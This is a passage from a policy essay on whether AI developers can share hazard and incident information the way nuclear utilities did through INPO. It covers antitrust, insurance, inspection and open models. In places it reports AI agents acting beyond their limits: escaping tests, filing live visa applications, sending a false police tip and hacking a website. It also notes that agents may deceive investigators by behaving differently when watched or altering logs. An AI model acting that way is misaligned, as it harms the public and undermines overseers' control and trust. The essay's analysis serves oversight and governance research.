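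*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's fuller Chinese-language account of The Information's story, adds that the membership rules were still undecided. The body was not expected to assess Meta or many developers of open models in its first round. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern.

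A common standard for reporting incidents would add something the forum lacks if it defines which events count and requires members to report them. Nobody had reported a launch by the start of December. The companies were still calling publicly for constraints on the most advanced models, as *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) describes.

Anthropic and OpenAI also made a more specific promise, to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Such evaluators could do some of what INPO's inspectors do. But INPO's teams include staff from other plants, who bring what they learn back to their own plants, while an evaluator's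 findings at Anthropic would help OpenAI only if the two companies agreed to share them.

### Attackers and a company's own mistakes

Most of what the forum describes involves attacks on models. All its examples of vulnerabilities are ways for an outsider to defeat a safeguard, and it defines threats as attackers. The early warnings it passed on concerned jailbreaks and malicious users. The federal definition of a control incident covers nearly the opposite set of cases, because it excludes those in which an attacker's instructions were the primary cause.

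The forum's agreement could still cover information about an escaped agent, either as a weakness or under "model autonomy", which the forum lists as a capability of concern. The permitted uses are also broad enough for other members to act on what they learn. But a member could easily keep such an event quiet.

Companies have good reasons to be more open about attackers than about their own mistakes. Someone who has jailbroken one company's model will probably try the next, so a warning is useful to everyone and causes little embarrassment. A report on a badly secured test may embarrass the company that ran it and help people sue it. But a successful jailbreak also exposes a weakness in the company's own safeguards, and Anthropic has published several such cases.

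Developers have also disclosed mistakes that involved no attacker. In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, or behaviour a model's developer did not intend, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In October Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it was testing. One model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website when the practice version failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

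These disclosures were more public than anything INPO does with its members' reports. But they came after the breach of Hugging Face had put the whole industry under scrutiny, so they may not show what developers would do under less pressure. Several of the events had also affected outsiders, who might have revealed them anyway. Disclosing an incident known only to a company's own staff would be a harder test of its willingness to share.

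Sometimes even the developer does not know that an incident has occurred. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Hoefer reports that the company did not detect it until late September. A nuclear plant's staff will almost always notice an unplanned shutdown, but an AI developer may have to search its records to find an incident.

A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would make it legally safer for AI companies to share both kinds of information. Its narrow antitrust exemption covers information about cyber and biological threats, attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, and loss of control over AI systems. In September someone familiar with the bill told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would allow companies to tell one another about their own accidents but not require them to, so outsiders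 would still find it hard to know whether they did. The forum could help by publishing how many reports it receives in each category and how many concern the sender's own mistakes.

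## Which of the conditions hold among AI developers

The record of INPO, WANO and Responsible Care suggests eight conditions that help firms share hazard information and act on it. The nuclear column describes American utilities once INPO was operating.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts the others | Yes | More after Bhopal, hardly at all after 1990 | Probably after a catastrophe, less clearly after a smaller accident |
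| Firms gain little from a rival's trouble | Yes | Partly | No |
| Similar systems and agreed definitions of events | Yes | Mostly no | Partly |
| Every firm that could cause the accident belongs | Yes, for commercial reactors | No | No |
| Independent staff inspect members | Yes | No, though outsiders now certify management systems | Not yet |
| Ignoring a lesson brings a penalty | Yes | Hardly ever | No |
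| A regulator stands behind the arrangement | Yes | Partly | Barely |
| The law protects firms that share | Largely | Partly | Partly |

None of the eight conditions fully holds among AI developers, but some matter more than others. A firm has a reason to warn its rivals if their losses would hurt it too, but that reason is weaker if it could win their customers. Inspectors, penalties and a regulator matter most when firms have little reason of their own to share hazard information, as is probably the case among AI developers.

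### Are AI firms hostages of one another?

After Three Mile Island, even well-run utilities lost money, and for a few years after Bhopal, chemical companies lost value when similar firms had accidents. Akhil Bhardwaj applied the hostage argument to AI in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article for Live Science. Bhardwaj writes that the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another. In Bhardwaj's view, if one firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take that as permission to do the same.

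Bhardwaj wants the companies to act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. The article mentions an AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia and warns that a later incident could shut down a power grid or a city's water system.

This argument combines two kinds of dependence. The utilities feared sharing the blame for one another's accidents, so each wanted the others to be safer and had a reason to warn them. Bhardwaj's reckless firm harms its rivals by drawing them into a race. A company in a race may want limits on everyone, but the race doesn't make it want its rivals to be safer, and it has a reason to keep what it knows to itself.

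Some evidence suggests that AI developers would share the blame for one another's accidents. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the AI industry or the safety advocates from within it. Trout argues that business customers struggle to foresee what an AI system will do once they use it widely, so they have to rely partly on the industry's reputation. Nuclear accidents have hurt operators far from the accident site. Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years after Fukushima, and the accident strengthened anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Switzerland.

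But customers and governments might blame only the firm responsible. A household in 1979 could not switch to another utility, whereas many of an AI developer's customers can switch to a competitor. Consumers can also compare the everyday reliability of AI products fairly easily, as Trout acknowledges. A government could ban one company's model and leave the others on sale. It might even protect the industry because it considers AI vital to national security. Trout notes that the more one expects such a rescue, the less one should expect a backlash.

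An accident at one AI developer would probably do the others great harm if it were a catastrophe, but little if it were an ordinary failure. If a chatbot gives a bank's customers false information, the bank can change supplier. If an AI system disables a power grid, legislators will ask whether other companies' models could do the same. No AI accident has yet been big enough to test this. Share prices may eventually help researchers measure how an accident at one developer affects another, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both racing to sell shares to the public in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (2026).

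Governments could also create a shared loss by law. Trout discusses a proposal to make the whole industry liable for losses left over from a catastrophe, but doubts it would be enough, because a similar arrangement did not make nuclear operators police one another before Three Mile Island.

### What a rival's accident is worth

A self-interested firm has less reason to warn its rivals when it would win more business from their accidents or when a warning would give away more of its competitive advantage. Both effects were close to zero for nuclear utilities and larger for chemical companies. They may be very large for AI developers.

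Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are six developers and that a serious accident at one would cost each of the others $20 billion. If a warning from one developer cut the risk of such an accident at each of the other five by 0.001, it would be worth 5 × 0.001 × $20 billion, or $100 million, to the sender. But if each of the others also won $15 billion of business from the damaged firm, its net loss would be $5 billion, and the warning would be worth only $25 million to the sender. A developer that had to reveal a training method worth $50 million to explain the danger would then keep quiet.

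If the gain rises to $25 billion, it exceeds the shared loss, and the warning is worth minus $25 million to the sender. Making it cheaper to write no longer helps, and a warning that prevented twice as many accidents would cost the sender twice as much. Only a penalty could make this firm share. The expected penalty would have to exceed $75 million, which is the $25 million loss plus the $50 million value of the secret. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the penalty itself would have to exceed $750 million.

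Nobody knows the real values, but a large gain is plausible because customers who leave one developer will probably move to another, and Trout thinks many developers fear falling behind more than a rare disaster. Many are start-ups that lose money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth.

The small number of developers is the best reason to think rivalry matters less than this. If a warning prevents an accident at one firm that would have hurt 21 others, the sender is one of those 21 and receives a twenty-first of their combined benefit. With six developers, the sender would receive a fifth. Six companies can also retaliate more easily against a member that receives warnings but shares none.

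The commercial value of keeping hazard information secret also depends on the hazard. Trout points out that a developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would win customers, so knowledge about common faults is commercially valuable. Preventing a very rare catastrophe brings in few customers, so a company may share that knowledge more readily. A company loses almost nothing by reporting that a known jailbreak works, but an account of how a training run produced an agent that escapes from tests could reveal a good deal about how to build capable agents.

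The Frontier Model Forum's limits on the use of shared information protect the company that shares it only if other members follow them. A coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of being ahead, but it would raise much harder antitrust questions than sharing information does.

### Similar systems, and what counts as an event

Reactor operators ran similar plants and had INPO's written criteria for deciding which events mattered, while chemical companies often had little to learn from one another's accidents.

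Frontier developers are closer to the utilities in this respect. Trout describes their common recipe as training enormous neural networks on very large datasets with abundant computing power. Several companies also test agents in similar ways, which is why OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach led others to find incidents of their own.

Definitions have improved too, but the three state laws do not cover most near misses, and companies do not have to use the broader federal definitions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will not be comparable if each company interprets vague criteria in its own way. It recommends specific thresholds, written with help from those who will have to report.

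The rapid replacement of models is the main reason to doubt that AI developers can learn from one another as reactor operators do. A lesson about a reactor's valves stays useful for years because the reactor runs for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may not have the same flaws. This is a good reason to write reports about things that change more slowly, such as how a company isolates its tests, who can switch off safeguards and how quickly staff notice something wrong. The Hugging Face breach raised questions of this kind.

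### The firms outside

INPO covers every commercial American reactor. Most small chemical companies, however, did not join Responsible Care, and the Frontier Model Forum's six members do not include SpaceXAI or the leading Chinese developers.

Some of the people who could cause an accident do not develop frontier models. Several companies publish their models' weights (the numbers a network learns in training), so anyone with enough computing power can run or modify those models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, points out that an industry body can bind its members but not a company that declines to join or someone who modifies an open model. Nuclear power has no equivalent problem, because a utility cannot distribute working copies of its reactor.

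A missing member matters more when one mistake is enough to cause a disaster. Trout explains this with the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning developers must each judge whether a powerful model is safe to release, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. With six developers, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. With twelve, it is 46 percent. Comparing evidence first can lower the chance of a mistake, but only among the developers that take part.

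Some dangers may appear only in the most advanced systems, which few companies can build, so the gaps may matter less for those dangers. The publicly known breaches by unreleased models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, both members of the forum. Six companies may make up most of the relevant industry, at least for now, and an arrangement among them could still prevent serious accidents, as INPO did without covering reactors abroad.

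The forum hopes to add members, but governments could increase membership more by requiring it for something every developer needs, as a presidential commission suggested for offshore drilling leases. People who use open models can't realistically be made members, so the only way to reach them is to publish the lesson.

### Inspectors who would see a rival's secrets

INPO inspects its members' plants. Responsible Care relies on certified management systems instead, and the forum has not described any inspectors. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could partly meet this condition if they are allowed to tell other companies what they find.

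*Beyond Training* excludes accredited laboratories and independent auditors from what it calls self-regulation because a developer's statement about its own model needs someone trustworthy to verify it. The paper does not rule out an industry body setting them up.

AI developers would find it hard to copy INPO's practice of borrowing staff from other utilities. A visiting engineer learns how to run a plant better and the host utility loses little, but an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic might learn how to build a better competing model. AI inspectors would probably have to be permanent staff, with limits on which companies they could join afterwards. They would then lose touch with current practice more quickly than INPO's borrowed staff do.

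Developers' safety teams know the systems far better than any outside inspector could, but a company's management can overrule them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from technological disasters to AI, argues that self-regulation means little unless experts inside an organisation are free to speak and act against its dominant incentives. At Peach Bottom, outside engineers found the sleeping operators and went to the regulator when managers ignored them. An inspector with the right to interview staff in private could serve the same purpose at an AI company.

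### Insurance as a penalty

INPO's members answered to their peers, their insurer and the NRC. Responsible Care did not use penalties, and the forum has published no penalty for a member that shares nothing or ignores a warning.

Trout proposes to supply one through compulsory insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells cover for AI risks, so the proposal deserves some extra scrutiny. According to the article, the company did not pay for the research.

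Under the proposal, only the few frontier developers would have to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need cover of about $2 billion or more. The policy would have to include the dangers that insurers usually exclude, such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer could not meet the requirement through a "captive", an insurer that it owns and that insures no one else, because a captive would do little to restrain its owner.

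Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such policies. Trout, who has talked with them, expects a few to cover several hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL. If they failed to agree, it would threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly, which would cost developers more.

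A mutual would make the shared loss explicit. If six developers divided a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay about $333 million, far more than the $5 million per reactor that a nuclear operator could owe in 1979 for another operator's accident. The mutual could also employ inspectors, require safeguards and fund safety research that no single company wants to pay for. Trout suggests that developers lend it engineers.

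The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff object that insurers will struggle to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Cyber insurers have had this problem for years. If a company's premiums depend mainly on its size and customers, it will not save money by improving its safety. Trout accepts much of this but replies that an insurer can refuse cover until a developer adopts a particular protection, and that even a crude premium makes a company pay for expanding a risky business.

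Refusing cover is probably the more useful tool, since NEIL's membership rule seems to have mattered more than its premiums. But if the law required cover, a refusal could stop a developer from operating. The mutual's other policyholders would be that developer's competitors, so they would be tempted to find its safeguards inadequate. The nuclear utilities could judge one another through INPO and NEIL without hoping to take one another's customers. An AI mutual would need independent directors to make these decisions and a regulator to hear appeals.

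It would also need a body like INPO to investigate events. Two billion dollars is small compared with the damage from the catastrophes that worry Trout, though it may not be possible to buy much more coverage. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. The proposal is valuable mainly because it would make every frontier developer accept conditions and inspection, and Congress could require those directly if insurance proved unworkable.

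### A regulator with the power to act

The NRC supported INPO. Federal agencies collected reports from chemical plants but did not enforce Responsible Care's codes. The state laws, European rules and federal task force that now deal with AI developers do not support the forum the way the NRC supports INPO.

The threat of regulation arguably matters more than a regulator's existing powers. Utilities feared stricter rules, and AI companies have plenty of reason to expect them. But the threat works best if companies believe that good behaviour will avert regulation. If legislators intend to regulate regardless, or never manage to pass a law, a developer gains little by sharing hazard information.

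Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about voluntary action. They take four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations to industry groups, including the forum, and two to national regulators. They think voluntary initiatives can draw on frontier developers' expertise and money without overburdening them.

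The paper addresses regulators as well as companies, which fits INPO's history. Its choice of cases is a weakness, because both are industries in which joint bodies had been key to improving safety. Responsible Care and the Center for Offshore Safety were also joint efforts, with weaker results. Successful cases can suggest what a voluntary body should do, but they need to be compared with weaker ones to find out whether doing it is enough.

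RAND compared seven American systems for enforcing security rules, including those in the nuclear and chemical industries. It questioned whether self-regulation is enough for AI security, because developers face competitive pressure and have adopted inconsistent measures. It also warned that overly strict government requirements could hold back innovation and keep small firms out. A duty to report serious events and near misses would cost less to meet than most security rules, so it is a reasonable place to start.

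Trout considers the opposite danger, that effective private regulation might leave the government with no expertise of its own. This could happen if an industry body keeps all the analysis to itself. A regulator that can read members' reports, as NRC inspectors can read INPO's reports, would learn from them.

### Antitrust law and the fear of lawsuits

The law largely shields INPO's reports, while chemical companies rely on anonymity and on leaving out incidents that might bring lawsuits. AI developers worry about liability and antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

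Most of the recent argument concerns agreements to slow down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and exemptions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit in September accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers.

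A developer that learns from a hazard report how a rival's agent escaped can still build and sell whatever it likes. American courts judge most cooperation between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing how much it harms competition against how much it helps. Sharing a report that helps every company make a safer product should usually pass this test.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about the harder case of an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption even for that, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that agencies would start trading off competition against other goals, which a 1978 Supreme Court decision arguably forbids. In that case, the Court rejected professional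 engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices led to unsafe work.

The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks antitrust law is more accommodating than the debate suggests. He says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several routes to joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Antitrust law has not stopped the forum's members from exchanging information, which they have done under their agreement since March 2025.

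Antitrust law may still make AI developers share less. The forum says that legal ambiguity can undermine sharing, and a company's lawyers may object even to an exchange that a court would probably allow, because defending it would be expensive. It can also be hard to distinguish sharing a warning from coordinating product decisions. If a warning about a new capability leads six companies to delay the same feature, a plaintiff may claim that they agreed to do so.

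The experts' preferred remedy is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. The forum could ask for one that covers only incident reports. Congress may go further by passing the exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but it is not yet law.

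Neither remedy addresses the fear that a candid report will become evidence in a suit by someone the accident harmed. The federal task force proposed limiting the liability of companies that report critical incidents, which addresses that fear more directly, but too much protection would weaken the incentive to avoid accidents. A better version might protect the analysis a company shares while still letting victims sue over the accident.

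### Warnings that teach the method

A report on a jailbreak may contain everything needed to repeat it, whereas a report that a relief valve has stuck open is of little use to a saboteur. If a developer finds that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, the questions that revealed this are also dangerous to share. Even stating that a training method produces a model that is expert at hacking may encourage a less careful company to try that method.

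This makes wide membership harder to achieve, because every extra recipient could leak the information. Open models make the problem worse, because their developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that runs its own model can block a jailbreak for all its users.

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear safety. Sophia Hatz's review of nuclear analogies describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. More complex safety technologies required more trust and closer technical work between the countries, because each country risked exposing sensitive information.

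Developers can reduce the danger by sharing what went wrong without the details needed to repeat it. A report on an escaped agent can explain which barrier failed and how staff found out, but omit the commands the agent used. For a jailbreak, the sender could give other developers a test to run, then publish a general description once they have fixed their models. Some recipients will need the full details to check a repair, and the forum is a suitable place to share them because its membership is restricted. But secrecy should have an end date. The vinyl chloride manufacturers also had a plausible reason to delay disclosure, and their workers kept breathing the gas during the delay.

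Much of what developers most need to learn from accidents is safe to disclose. For example, an outsider gains little from knowing that nobody was watching a test overnight. Companies may call such details dangerous when they are only embarrassing, but an independent analyst could check the claim.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Much of this literature concerns weapons, arms races and the International Atomic Energy Agency, but a newer group of studies covers domestic safety regulation, which is closer to INPO's work. Many people think AI and nuclear technology differ too much for such comparisons to be useful. Hatz collects several objections, and how strong they are depends on which part of nuclear history is compared with AI.

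Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. This is a serious objection to copying arms control, but it hardly applies to INPO, whose founders were utilities, most of them privately owned. Software is also hard to monitor from outside, unlike uranium. A sharing system depends less on outside detection because firms report their own events, but they have to notice those events first, and AI developers have not always done so promptly.

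Critics also say that experts disagree about the dangers of AI, while the bombing of Hiroshima left no doubt about nuclear weapons. The contrast with nuclear reactors is smaller, because many utilities did not take the possibility of a severe accident seriously until they had seen one. Even so, a developer that thinks loss of control is a fantasy will not spend much on reporting near misses.

The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is stronger. A reactor makes heat, and engineers can list most of the ways it can fail. The same AI model may write software and answer medical questions, so no single sheet could classify every harmful event. A sharing system would have to begin with a few kinds of failure, such as models escaping from tests and the theft of model weights. AI is also changing quickly and unpredictably, and Hatz suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster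 than researchers can study it.

Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, widen the range of policies that people will consider, and help people avoid arrangements that are unlikely to work. One such concept is that a firm weighs the shared loss from a rival's accident against its own gain. That gain is probably much larger for AI developers than for utilities, which is a reason to doubt that developers will copy the utilities unprompted.

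This defence is limited because an analogy that can teach through both similarities and differences may seem to support almost anything. An analogy is more useful when someone states in advance which features matter and then compares several industries. The evidence on INPO comes from a single case, and it also has two other problems that Hatz notes, a biased historical record and no way to rerun history.

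Hatz's list omits one difference that may become important. An AI agent, unlike a reactor, may deceive its operators by behaving differently under observation or altering the records that investigators need. INPO could assume that a reactor would not falsify its instrument readings, even if they were sometimes misleading. Investigators of AI accidents will need logs that the model cannot change.

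### Does a major accident have to come first?

INPO, WANO, Responsible Care and the Center for Offshore Safety were all set up after disasters, which is a discouraging pattern. The near miss at Davis-Besse had not been enough to make the utilities organise.

A disaster is not always enough to make an industry share hazard information effectively, as the weakness of the offshore centre indicates, and it can also make an industry more secretive. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Trout, citing a 1983 Washington Post article, writes that other nuclear operators pressed the two companies to settle to avoid further public fallout. The same shared interest that led operators to create INPO also led them to help keep hazard information out of court.

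An AI disaster would increase the shared loss and might bring a strong regulator. But developers would still compete, and the survivors could gain a great deal from the failure of the company responsible. Companies might also rush their reporting system and design it badly. The forum warns that present norms and institutions will be difficult to revise once a major incident forces quick decisions. The first major AI accident may also do more physical harm to the public than Three Mile Island did.

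AI developers have taken some steps without a disaster to prompt them. They set up the forum before any major accident, and the breach of Hugging Face, a much smaller event than Three Mile Island, led to public disclosures and a joint appeal for action. The breach probably drew this response because it was publicized, whereas few people outside the nuclear industry had heard of the Davis-Besse incident in 1977.

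None of this has yet produced a duty to share hazard information or an inspector with a right of access to the companies. Governments can require both before an accident, and Trout presents compulsory insurance partly as a way to do so. If governments leave this to the companies, promises made after a breach that killed nobody may weaken even sooner than those made after a disaster.
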